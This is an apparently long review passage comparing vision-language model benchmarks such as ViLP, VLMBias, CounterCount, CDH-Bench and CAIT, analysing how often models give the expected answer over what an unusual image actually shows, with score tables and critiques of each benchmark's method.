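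- *P*(unexpected answer | *Q*, *I*) should be high, and *P*(usual answer | *Q*, *I*) low.

The flamingo question meets the first condition because its wording alone brings a flamingo to mind, and the second because anyone who looks at the picture of the tiger will change their answer. The researchers relied on human expectations for these probabilities when building the set, but they also checked the questions on GPT-4o. Without an image, it gave the usual answer to 92% of the questions when the extra sentence was included and 71% when it was left out. It almost never gave an unexpected answer.

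That difference of 21 points matters because some of the usual answers come from the sentence rather than from common sense. One question states that an umbrella could have a saxophone as its handle, then asks what the handle is in a picture of an umbrella with a banana for a handle. A model that answers "saxophone" has followed the sentence, since nobody expects an umbrella to have a saxophone handle. For such questions, the version without the sentence is the better test of a prior.

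The researchers had GPT-4 write image descriptions, which they passed to the image generators DALL·E 3 and Flux. Some scenes took hundreds of attempts. Human reviewers selected the images and removed questions that were too easy for models. ViLP's scores therefore measure how models perform on cases chosen to be hard for them, and can't be used to estimate how often models misidentify unexpected objects in general.

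The answers are single words, which a program checks against a list of synonyms. Models can make more kinds of error here than on ROME's yes-or-no questions, since they could call the tiger a flamingo, a cat or a dog. But the published scores count only right answers, so they don't show what share of the errors matched the prior.

### Scores with and without the misleading sentence

People with doctoral-level education scored 98% or more on the unexpected objects. Their score may be slightly too high, because the researchers updated the list of synonyms after hearing their answers. With the sentence included, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the 24 models tested, at 70%. The table shows a selection of the models, which date from 2023 and 2024.

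| Respondent | Unexpected object, with sentence | Unexpected object, without | Usual object, with sentence | Usual object, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| GPT-4o, no image | 0 | 0 | 92 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 | 59 | 84 | 87 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 67 | 61 | 77 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 56 | 91 | 88 |
| GPT-4V | 58 | 38 | 88 | 85 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55 | 69 | 83 | 80 |
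| Qwen2-VL-7B | 51 | 49 | 83 | 80 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35 | 42 | 81 | 74 |

(Per cent of answers correct, rounded.)

The researchers expected the misleading sentence to lower accuracy on unexpected objects, but 18 of the 24 models did better with it than without it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 10 points and GPT-4V's by 19. LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy fell, as expected. In one example, that model repeats the answer contained in the sentence, but identifies the objects correctly when the sentence is removed.

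Luo and colleagues suggest that the sentence helps stronger models by making clear what the question is about. It may also act as a hint, since saying that flamingos often stand on one leg before asking which animal is doing so in the picture may imply that the answer is unexpected. Neither explanation accounts for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had the highest score of any model without the sentence and lost 15 points with it. The benefit to stronger models also contrasts with Wang and colleagues' finding that prompts endorsing the usual answer lowered accuracy for ByteDance's Seed 1.6. The two kinds of prompt needn't have the same effect, because a general statement about flamingos leaves open what the picture shows, while an endorsement recommends a particular answer.

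Some of the lowest scores reflect the answers' format. Cambrian-8B scored 9% with the sentence and 33% without it, but it ignored the instruction to answer in one word 62% of the time with the sentence and 30% without it. Luo's team checked these answers by hand and found that 59% were correct in context, which would raise its score with the sentence to 48%. LLaVA lost credit on ROME in a similar way.

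### Why an unexpected object can be harder than an unexpected colour

Visual CounterFact and ViLP both tested Qwen2-VL-7B. In Visual CounterFact, recolouring an object lowered the model's accuracy on "this" questions by less than 2 points, whereas in ViLP its accuracy was about 32 points lower on unexpected objects than on usual ones, with or without the extra sentence. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the tests.

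One likely reason is the amount of evidence in the picture. A blue strawberry is blue over nearly its whole surface, so almost any patch of the fruit supports the right answer. Its outline and texture suggest red only through the model's knowledge of strawberries. The tiger in ViLP is harder because part of the picture supports the wrong answer. The animal is pink and stands on one leg in the water, as a flamingo would, and only its body and head identify it as a tiger. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all called it a flamingo, although three of the four recognised the penguin.

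Another question is which animal "stores fat in its humps", with pictures of a camel, a humped horse and a humped tiger. According to Luo and colleagues, the same four models answered "camel" every time. Their prior may have outweighed the image, but the humps are also real visual evidence for a camel. A neutral question, such as "What animal is this?", would help distinguish these explanations. If a model then answered "horse" for the humped horse, the wording of the original question would probably have caused the error. If it still answered "camel", the error could come from how it perceived an animal with mixed features.

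The models' explanations suggest that both faults occur. One model, asked to explain its answer before giving it, mentioned buildings like those around Tiananmen Square in Beijing next to the Eiffel Tower, but answered "Paris" on the grounds that the tower stands only there. This looks like prior override, as far as a model's stated reasons can be trusted. Another model, shown a stapler looking at tiny organisms, described it as a microscope with eyes and hands. It seems to have misidentified the object, although the question may have influenced its description by mentioning that microscopes are used for this.

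ViLP's usual images don't show which fault is more common. GPT-4o got 91% of them right with the extra sentence and 92% with no image. A correct "flamingo" is therefore no evidence that a model can identify animals in ViLP's pictures. A control could test this by pairing a picture of a tiger, preferably in the same style and pose, with a neutral question.

When Luo's team shrank, blurred or pixelated the pictures, accuracy on unexpected objects dropped quickly. GPT-4o did worse on degraded pictures of the usual objects than with no picture, so it didn't simply fall back on its prior when the picture was unclear. The researchers also remade 45 examples in a more realistic style. With the extra sentence, the four models they tested scored between 1 and 4 points lower on unexpected objects in this style. The change is small for so few examples, but there is no sign that the cartoonish style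 of the original pictures had made the test harder.

*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) tests the role of evidence more directly by varying its amount while keeping the object the same. It colours between 0% and 100% of the pixels in line drawings of objects from Visual CounterFact and finds the point at which a model names the colour. It tests each object's usual colour and an unusual one, along with plain shapes that have no usual colour. If an apple needs a larger share of blue pixels than a plain shape before a model calls it blue, the model's prior is probably the reason. Visual CounterFact tests only the easy end of this scale, where the whole object has changed colour.

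### What single objects on white backgrounds leave untested

Golovanevsky and colleagues chose white backgrounds because backgrounds are known to influence how models recognise objects. This makes the colour test cleaner, but also easier than a test on most photographs. The model doesn't have to find the strawberry among other objects, and it can't mistakenly give the strawberry another object's colour. The image also has no context, such as a garden or a bowl of cream, to strengthen the expectation of red.

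The size pictures each show two objects that differ greatly in size and stand on a common line. A model can answer the "this" question by comparing the areas they cover, without working out how big a fly or a strawberry would be in a real scene. In a photograph, the nearer of two objects can cover more of the image and still be the smaller one. Visual CounterFact removes this difficulty by design, so high scores on it don't show that a model can judge unusual sizes in scenes with depth.

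Models score much lower on busier images. In the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, most models answered only about 30% of colour questions about counter-intuitive scenes correctly. Lin and colleagues suspect that models attach colours to the wrong objects or fall back on the usual colour, and consider poor colour perception a less likely cause. The images, questions and models all differ from those in Visual CounterFact, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't isolate the effect of the background. Measuring that effect would require testing the same blue strawberry on a white background and in a crowded fruit bowl, with a red strawberry in each setting as the control.

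## Counting an added leg or stripe in VLMBias and CounterCount

Recolouring a strawberry hardly lowered the accuracy of the small open models that Golovanevsky and colleagues tested, but much stronger models usually miscount a dog's legs when one has been added. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five leading models of early 2025 to count the legs of altered animals, and the models were right about 2% of the time.

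The VLMBias benchmark covers animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. In most pictures, the researchers changed one signature element, such as a leg, a stripe or a star. They worded the questions neutrally, calling a Nike swoosh a "stylized curve" and a dog "this animal".

### A logo with a fourth stripe

The team made the animal and logo pictures with image generators and the pictures for the other five subjects with code. OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known kinds of animal, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The team kept the 91 pictures in which the legs were clearly countable, 23 of three-legged birds and 68 of five-legged mammals. The generators tended to return to the ordinary version, as DALL-E 2 did when ROME was made. When asked for an Audi with five rings, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew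 four.

Every picture comes in three sizes, with the longer side at 384, 768 or 1,152 pixels, so 464 different pictures make 1,392 images. The models answer three questions about each. For a shoe with four stripes in place of Adidas's three, they amount to this:

| Question (paraphrased) | Correct answer | Expected but wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many stripes does the logo have? | 4 | 3 |
| Count the stripes in the logo. | 4 | 3 |
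| Is this the usual version of the logo? | No | Yes |

With three sizes, the two counting questions produce six answers for one shoe. Suppose the correct answer is 4 and a model answers 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Its accuracy is one in six, or 17%. Its bias rate, the share of answers that match the expected but wrong count of 3, is four in six, or 67%. The 5 is an ordinary miscount, so it counts as neither correct nor biased. The researchers score the yes-or-no question separately.

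### Perfect scores on normal pictures, 17% on altered ones

As a control, Vo and colleagues showed the models 66 unaltered pictures, covering every subject except the patterned grids, which the researchers had invented. The models named each animal, logo, flag or board and gave its usual count without error. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%.

| Model | All subjects | Animal legs | Yes-or-no question | Bias rate |
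|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 16.02 | 0.00 | 20.63 | 76.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | 16.59 | 0.00 | 23.08 | 76.63 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 13.88 | 9.52 | 26.10 | 76.62 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 18.50 | 0.92 | 26.15 | 74.81 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 20.25 | 0.18 | 29.61 | 73.66 |
| Mean | 17.05 | 2.12 | 25.11 | 75.70 |

(Per cent, altered pictures; the first column and the bias rate also include unaltered illusions.)

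Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the usual number of legs in all 546 of their answers about animals. Chance played little part in such errors. When the researchers ran two models five times on the whole benchmark, o4-mini answered only 30% of the questions correctly at least once, and Sonnet 3.7 only 23%. GPT-5, which the researchers added later, scored 31% overall and 85% on chess pieces, but only 5% on legs.

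The yes-or-no results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the correct answer is "yes" for every normal picture and "no" for every altered one. Without ROME's paired scoring, a tendency to answer "yes" could explain the results. The same problem affects another test, in which the models saw a normal animal and its altered version side by side and had to say whether both had the same number of legs. They correctly said "no" only 12% of the time.

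### Which subjects involve common sense

The 17.05% is a plain average over seven subjects that test different things.

| Subject | Different pictures | What the researchers changed | Accuracy (%) | Bias rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 91 | One leg added | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Logos | 69 | Stripes, curves, circles, points or prongs | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Flags | 40 | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25 | 88.92 |
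| Chess pieces | 48 | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | 28 | One row or column added or removed | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Optical illusions | 132 | Correct answer reversed in half of them | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | 56 | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |

Legs are the clearest case of common sense. The number of stripes on a shoe or stars on a flag is closer to a memorised fact, but the model has also learned it before it processes the picture. For these three subjects, average accuracy is about 6% and the bias rate about 92%, so the problem for common sense is worse than the headline figures suggest. Chess and other board games also have usual counts that a model can memorise, although their larger numbers make them harder to count.

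The optical illusions raise the overall accuracy without showing any skill. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Half of the VLMBias illusions are originals like this, and in the other half the researchers made the difference real. A model that always gave the textbook answer would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered ones, averaging 50%. GPT-4.1 came close to this, with 92% and 5%. Sonnet 3.7 scored higher on the altered ones, with 43% and 66%, so its similar average has a different cause. The bias rate is of little use here because, on a yes-or-no question, it nearly equals the error rate, and it includes errors on the originals, where the textbook answer was correct.

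In the patterned grids, the expectation comes from the rest of the picture rather than from prior knowledge. Each cell holds a few dots or tally marks, in numbers that rise regularly towards the middle, and one cell breaks the rule. Of the wrong answers about that cell, 56% give the number that would fit the pattern. Vo and colleagues count this as bias too. It suggests that models may fill in a detail from its surroundings even when they have never seen the subject before, which could also contribute to the errors on flags and animals.

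### Small details and weak counting

A model could fail on these pictures because it can't make out a small element or because it counts badly, even if its prior plays no part. Some of the differences within subjects suggest that small details are a problem. Accuracy was 18% on shoe logos but only 0.4% on car logos, which take up much less of the picture. The models also did better on the stars of a flag (12%) than on its stripes (5%), which lie right next to each other. Tripling the length and width of the images raised average accuracy only from 15% to 18%. The researchers conclude that a lack of detail isn't the cause, but enlarging a picture adds no information, and a car badge remains the same small part of the car.

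Weak counting is also a problem. Vo and colleagues cite an earlier test in which models counted objects in ordinary photographs with only 20–48% accuracy, and *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) cites evidence that models have trouble counting more than 20 objects. In July 2026, *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) still described these models as struggling with basic object counting. The perfect scores on normal pictures don't rule out weak counting, because a model that recognises a Go board can answer "19 lines" without counting. They show that the model knows the usual number, but not that it could count 18 lines on an unfamiliar grid.

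A better control would use small numbers of things that have no usual count. Vo's team did this with one small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, which had to tell four plain rectangles from five. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for telling four-legged animals from five-legged ones, which is no better than guessing. The familiar subject made the task harder, but the model wasn't good at telling four from five even with rectangles.

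On the patterned grids, about a third of all answers were neither correct nor what the pattern predicted, while on animal legs only about 4% were neither correct nor the usual number. If the models were simply poor at counting legs, more of them should have answered "six" for a five-legged dog. However, a model that overlooks one of the five legs will answer "four", which is the usual number, so with one added leg the bias rate can't distinguish a model that missed the extra leg from one that registered it and still answered from its prior. A separate test of LLaVA-OneVision's image encoder suggests that the encoder did register it.

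The best behavioural evidence for the prior comes from changing the words while leaving the picture alone. When the researchers named the subject in the question, for example by replacing "puzzle" with "Sudoku", the average accuracy of o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 fell by about 5 points. o4-mini's accuracy on chess pieces dropped from 44% to 16%. Writing the name above the picture lowered the average for all five models by a similar amount. The elements to be counted were just as visible as before, so poor vision and weak counting can't explain the drop. The name made no difference on animals, but accuracy there was already close to zero.

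### How people do with a brief look

To check that the animal pictures weren't confusing, Vo and colleagues tested 78 people online. Each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions, half of them about altered animals, and saw each picture for a fixed time before answering.

| Viewing time (seconds) | Altered animals, correct (%) | Altered animals, usual number (%) | Normal animals, correct (%) |
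|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 34 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 18 | 99 |
| 1.0 | 83 | 14 | 98 |
| 2.0 | 94 | 5 | 100 |

The paper's conclusion reports human accuracy of roughly 45% to 96% on the benchmark, but the participants saw only animals, and they scored from 50% to 94% on the altered ones. Nobody has shown how well people count the rows of the altered Go boards or the stripes of the altered flags, where expecting the usual number might mislead them too.

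People who saw a picture for a fifth of a second also tended to give the usual number, which accounted for about two thirds of their errors. With two seconds, the tendency almost disappeared. The comparison with models isn't quite fair, because the participants could choose from a list of answers while the models had to produce a number. But that can't account for the difference between 94% and 2%, and the pictures must be clear enough to count.

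### CounterCount's smaller numbers and larger changes

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) object that existing datasets on counting bias, including VLMBias, are small, often use numbers so large that it is hard to separate bias from difficulty, or contain ambiguous images. The objection about large numbers applies to chess pieces, boards and some flags, but not to animal legs. The objection about ambiguity doesn't apply to animal legs either, given how well people did with two seconds.

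Their own dataset uses mostly small numbers and covers many more kinds of object. It has 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, with 379 subjects in 17 categories and 228 kinds of part. The altered pictures include a rabbit with four ears, a giraffe with five heads and a car with six wheels. The researchers made each normal picture with Google's Nano Banana image generator, then had the same model change one part while keeping the background, lighting and viewpoint. They checked each pair by hand and regenerated those that failed.

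Every question asks how many of a given part the subject has. In the multiple-choice version, the four options are the altered number, the usual number and two others. In the open-ended version, the model completes a sentence such as "The parrot has". The team left out yes-or-no questions because models tend to answer "yes". It tested 14 open models and two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning switched off.

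| Respondent and format | Normal, correct (%) | Altered, correct (%) | Altered, usual number (%) | Altered, other error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models, multiple choice | 91.6 | 49.5 | 39.1 | 11.4 |
| 16 models, open | 90.9 | 46.8 | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| People, multiple choice | 98.9 | 97.5 | – | – |

In the multiple-choice version, the models chose the usual number in 77% of their errors on altered pictures. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. Many of the changes also add more than one part, so overlooking just one wouldn't give the usual number, although it would for a five-legged dog.

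The human scores probably overstate how accurate individual people are. Alzahrani and colleagues took the majority answer of 25 annotators for each picture. If each annotator had been right only 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still have been right about 98% of the time. The annotators had also passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect unusual counts. When the team told the models to expect them too, however, the models' average accuracy rose by only about 4 points.

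Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open models did much better there, Google's Gemma-4-31B with 64.6% and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below the best open models. An earlier version of CounterCount, with 168 pairs, gives the bias rate for each of seven older models:

| Model | Open, correct | Open, usual number | Multiple choice, correct | Multiple choice, usual number |
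|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.1 | 41.2 | 52.1 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.6 | 33.0 | 53.8 | 30.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.1 | 26.1 | 44.5 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.8 | 35.7 | 44.7 | 32.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34.1 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 41.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.1 | 51.5 | 43.6 | 40.0 |

(Per cent of answers on altered pictures, averaged over ten categories.)

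Models with similar accuracy can fail for different reasons. Gemma-3-4B and Claude Haiku 4.5 both answered a little over a third of the open questions correctly. Haiku gave the usual number in half of all its answers and made few other errors, whereas Gemma-3-4B gave the usual number in 26% of its answers and miscounted in other ways in 36%. Weak counting is therefore at least as important as the prior in explaining Gemma-3-4B's errors.

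Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced subjects' names with general terms, such as "animal" for "parrot", and found almost no change in accuracy or bias. Adding the name made no difference for animals in VLMBias either. A clear picture of a parrot seems enough to prompt the usual number. A name may matter more where the model has to work out what a diagram or board represents.

### Changes that models miss most often

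In CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the correct answer was two, but only 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on the normal pictures did not fall in this way, presumably because the models didn't need to count. The models also did poorly when the correct answer was zero or one. Those answers came mostly from pictures where the researchers had removed something.

The models showed much more bias when a part was removed than when one was added, giving the usual number in 64–67% of cases after a removal and 22–36% after an addition. Poor counting does not easily explain this, since a model that overlooks one leg of a three-legged dog would answer "two", not "four". Part of the effect may come from models reasonably inferring a hidden leg, since many photographs of dogs show one leg hidden behind another and the question asks how many legs the dog has, not how many are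 visible.

Accuracy also varied with the type of subject, averaging 20% on altered bugs, 29% on mythical creatures and 82% on household items across both formats. The models gave the usual number for 73% of the bugs but only 9% of the household items. Thin, crowded legs could explain the difference as easily as a stronger prior could, and the published averages don't separate the two.

Accuracy on altered flags was 78% in CounterCount and 9% in VLMBias. The two tested different models, but the gap is probably mainly due to how the flags were altered. VLMBias adds or removes a single star or stripe, so a model may have to tell 14 stripes from 13, while one of CounterCount's examples is a Japanese flag with three red circles instead of one. Neither figure therefore measures how well models read unusual flags in general.

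### Why a number is harder to report than a colour

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL did much worse with altered leg counts than with altered colours. When Lietzow and colleagues asked it for the colour in the picture, recolouring had only a small effect on its performance. Vo and colleagues found that it counted the legs of altered animals correctly 0.18% of the time. The two experiments used different pictures and questions.

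Evidence supports some of the reasons. To count, a model has to find each element and keep a running total, whereas it can read a colour from almost any part of the object. The fall in accuracy with larger numbers and the errors on plain rectangles both support this. The altered element is also often a small part of the picture, and the results for car and shoe logos suggest that its size matters.

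Other explanations are conjecture. One is that most of the visual evidence agrees with the usual answer, as it did for ViLP's pink tiger. A five-legged dog has all four legs that a model expects, plus one more, while a blue strawberry has no red on it. This explanation doesn't fit removals well, because the bias is even stronger when an expected leg is missing.

The prior may also be stronger for numbers than for colours. Strawberries are white or green before they ripen, and odd lighting can change the colour of anything in a photograph, but a model's training images will include very few dogs with five legs. Neither benchmark measured each model's confidence in the usual number without a picture, so this explanation is untested.

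## Unusual scenes compared with normal ones in CDH-Bench and ContraSense

The results on altered colours and altered counts came from different datasets, so differences in the pictures and questions may help explain why models did so much worse on legs than on strawberries. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same eight models on counts, attributes and relations in one benchmark, and the drop in accuracy for counts was between the other two. In multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was lower on altered pictures than on normal ones by 26 points for counts, 29 points for attributes and 22 points for relations.

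### Three hundred matched pairs

CDH-Bench consists of 300 pairs of generated pictures, with one unusual and one normal picture in each pair. The two pictures have the same subject, viewpoint, background and style, as far as the image generator allowed, and differ in the one thing that the question asks about. People checked that the unusual feature was clear and that the normal picture had nothing odd in it. *CDH-Bench* gives the three main types of pair. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026), which uses the pairs to test a correction method, gives the number of pairs in each subtype.

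| Type | Subtypes (pairs) | Example of an altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Four subtypes, including body parts, animal parts and everyday objects (25 each) | A chicken with six wings |
| Attributes | Colour (25), material (25), temperature (20), physical state (15), light or transparency (15) | A blue banana |
| Relations | Space, size, function, animal behaviour, cause (20 each) | Mice hunting a cat |

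The models answer the same two questions about each picture in a pair. For the chicken, the yes-or-no question is "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" The multiple-choice question is how many wings it has, and the options are two, four, six and eight. The options always include the correct answers for both pictures, plus two others.

Chen and colleagues compare the results with three formulas:

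accuracy drop = accuracy on normal images − accuracy on altered images

relative drop = accuracy drop ÷ accuracy on normal images

commonsense collapse rate = expected but wrong answers on altered images ÷ all wrong answers on altered images

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 94.65% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on normal images and 58.86% on altered ones. Its accuracy fell by 35.79 points, a relative drop of 37.8% (35.79 ÷ 94.65). The percentages are consistent with 299 scored answers on altered images, 176 right and 123 wrong. Of the wrong answers, 90 were the one common sense would suggest, so the collapse rate is 73.2% (90 ÷ 123). The bias rate, which is the share of all answers that were wrong in this way, is 30% (90 ÷ 299).

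Matched pairs narrow down how much of this could be prior override. GPT-5.4 got 16 normal pictures wrong. Even if all 16 were among the 90 pairs in which it wrongly gave the usual answer for the altered picture, it would still have been right about the normal picture in 74 of those pairs. Between 25% and 30% of all pairs therefore show the pattern that override would produce. But a model with poor vision can also get the normal picture right by relying on common sense, as InstructBLIP may have done on ROME, so Chen and colleagues go too far in arguing that override is the best explanation for such pairs.

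### Eight models by type of change

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the altered pictures in both formats.

| Model | Yes/no, altered | Yes/no, normal | Multiple choice, altered | Multiple choice, normal | Collapse rate | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.33 | 87.67 | 81.67 | 89.00 | 58.18 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75.87 | 93.98 | 74.37 | 95.55 | 81.69 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.67 | 91.33 | 71.67 | 94.33 | 71.76 | 20.3 |
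| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.00 | 88.33 | 66.00 | 87.33 | 74.51 | 25.3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 76.67 | 91.67 | 64.67 | 91.67 | 77.36 | 27.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.67 | 93.33 | 64.67 | 94.00 | 85.85 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.67 | 93.33 | 58.86 | 94.65 | 73.17 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.00 | 93.33 | 53.33 | 94.33 | 78.57 | 36.7 |

(Per cent. The last two columns are for multiple choice, and the bias rate follows from the collapse rate and accuracy.)

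Qwen3.5-Plus's score is a little too high. Its percentages imply that only 277 of its 300 multiple-choice answers on altered images were counted. Counting the other 23 as wrong would lower its accuracy to 69%.

The models differ in which type of change gives them most trouble.

| Model | Attributes | Counts | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 (81) | 79 (43) | 82 (56) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 76 (96) | 75 (67) | 73 (81) |
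| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69 (77) | 69 (58) | 77 (83) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 (83) | 65 (74) | 75 (60) |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 54 (87) | 71 (66) | 69 (74) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69 (97) | 47 (79) | 78 (86) |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 (88) | 48 (54) | 71 (86) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53 (91) | 43 (67) | 64 (81) |

(Multiple choice on altered images: per cent correct, with the collapse rate in brackets.)

Kimi K2.5 did much worse on counts than on attributes, and Doubao Seed 1.8 did the reverse. Both differences are larger than the margin of error, which is up to 10 points for each accuracy score because there are only about 100 pictures per type. Chen and colleagues conclude that counting is the most persistent source of lower scores. Counts have the lowest average accuracy on altered pictures in multiple choice, 62%, but the models also did worst on counts in the normal pictures. The average drop from normal to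 altered pictures is larger for attributes than for counts in multiple choice, and larger for relations than for counts in the yes-or-no format.

Counting was much harder in VLMBias than in CDH-Bench. Leading models almost never noticed a single extra leg in VLMBias. The changes in CDH-Bench are often larger, such as four extra wings, which may explain why counting didn't stand out as especially hard there.

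### Collapse rates and chance

With three wrong options, as in CounterCount, random errors would give a collapse rate of 33%. All eight overall rates are well above that, so the errors lean towards the usual answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's counting errors are an exception, because only nine of the 21 were the usual answer and chance alone would produce about seven. They therefore provide little evidence of a prior. Its attribute errors provide more, as 13 of the 16 were the usual answer.

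Still, 33% is a low baseline, because models are not equally likely to choose each wrong option. For one question about the density of a piece of foam, the options are "dense and heavy" (the right answer for the altered picture), "light and airy", "medium" and "solid". A model that misjudges the foam will probably choose "light and airy", since the other two fit neither picture well. A photograph also can't directly show how heavy foam is or how hot an object is, so some of the usual answers may be sensible inferences. This could help explain why attributes have the highest average collapse rate, 88%. The paper reports no human scores, which would show which pictures are unclear.

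The collapse rate also does not measure how often a model fails. Kimi K2.5 has a higher rate than GPT-5.4 (86% versus 73%), but both gave the expected but wrong answer to about 30% of the questions.

### How a leaning towards "no" affects the score

As in VLMBias, the right answer in the paper's yes-or-no examples is "yes" for the normal picture and "no" for the altered one. A model that always said "no" would therefore get every altered picture right and every normal one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model to do better on altered pictures than on normal ones in this format, so Chen and colleagues suspected that it leaned toward "no". They suggest that a cautious model may say "no" more often because the question mentions both the usual and the unusual state. This would be the opposite of the common tendency to say "yes", which *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language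 Models Say Yes* (2026) describes across many tasks.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a leaning from the ability to tell the pictures apart. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies it to the question of whether two pictures show the same animal. Let *H* be the share of "yes" answers when "yes" is right and *F* the share when it is wrong. The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

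*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of picture better. A positive *c* means that it leans towards "no", and a negative *c* that it leans towards "yes". The CDH-Bench scores give these values:

| Model | "Yes" to normal pictures, *H* (%) | "Yes" to altered pictures, *F* (%) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.67 | 9.67 | 2.46 | 0.07 |
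| GPT-5.4 | 93.33 | 36.33 | 1.85 | −0.58 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leans only slightly towards "no". With the same *d′* and no leaning, it would score about 89% on both kinds of picture. GPT-5.4 would score about 82% on both, instead of 64% on the altered ones, so most of the 27-point gap between the two models on altered pictures comes from their different leanings. GPT-5.4's prior may still be overriding the visual evidence, because the prior also favours "yes". Reversing half the questions ("Does the chicken have 6 wings and not 2 wings?") would distinguish a habit of saying "yes" from an expectation that chickens have 2 wings.

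Multiple choice avoids this problem, but some of its questions ask what is unusual about a picture even when the picture is normal. One pair shows a person's hands, with a sixth finger on the right hand in the altered version, and asks "What is unusual about the hands in this image?" For the normal picture, the answer counted as correct is that both hands have five fingers. This wording hints at the right answer for the altered picture and misleads models about the normal one, so it reduces the drop in accuracy from normal to altered pictures.

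Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking chose the six-finger option for both pictures. This was marked correct for the altered picture, but when the model answered a yes-or-no question about that same picture, it counted five fingers on each hand.

### Reversed actions in CAIT

Only 20 of CDH-Bench's pairs concern animal behaviour. *Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAIT, a larger test of who does what to whom. It has 400 scenes of reversed actions, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger or a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. GPT-4o-mini wrote ordinary sentences and swapped the subject and object, a Google image generator drew the swapped version, and people removed unclear pictures. The model being tested has to choose which sentence, the ordinary or the swapped one, better describes the picture.

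Recognising a rabbit and a tiger doesn't help a model choose between the sentences, because both mention the two animals. The average CLIP similarity between the pictures and the sentences was 0.295 for both the right and the reversed sentences. CAIT is therefore also a compositional test. A model that can't work out which animal is chasing the other should be right about half the time, while one that always follows its prior should never be right.

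| Respondent | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| People (five annotators) | 94.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 |
| Six open models with extended reasoning | 54.5–68.3 |
| Eight open models without it | 32.8–47.5 |

Seven of the eight models in the last group scored 42% or less, which is too far below 50% on 400 questions to be due to chance, although Ling and colleagues describe the group as performing at chance level. These seven chose the usual sentence more often than not, so an inability to work out the roles can't fully explain their scores. The eighth, LLaVA-NeXT, scored 47.5%, and its much lower F1 score suggests that it mostly picked the same letter whatever the picture showed.

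A second experiment gives better evidence of override. Each model described the picture, and three proprietary models then answered the question from the description alone. With Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions, the proprietary models were right 76% of the time on average, compared with 38% for Qwen3-VL-8B itself. Its descriptions must often have made the reversed action clear, even though it chose the usual sentence when it answered directly. With LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions, the score was only 55%. Either LLaVA-NeXT misread the scenes or it replaced the unusual action with the usual one when describing them.

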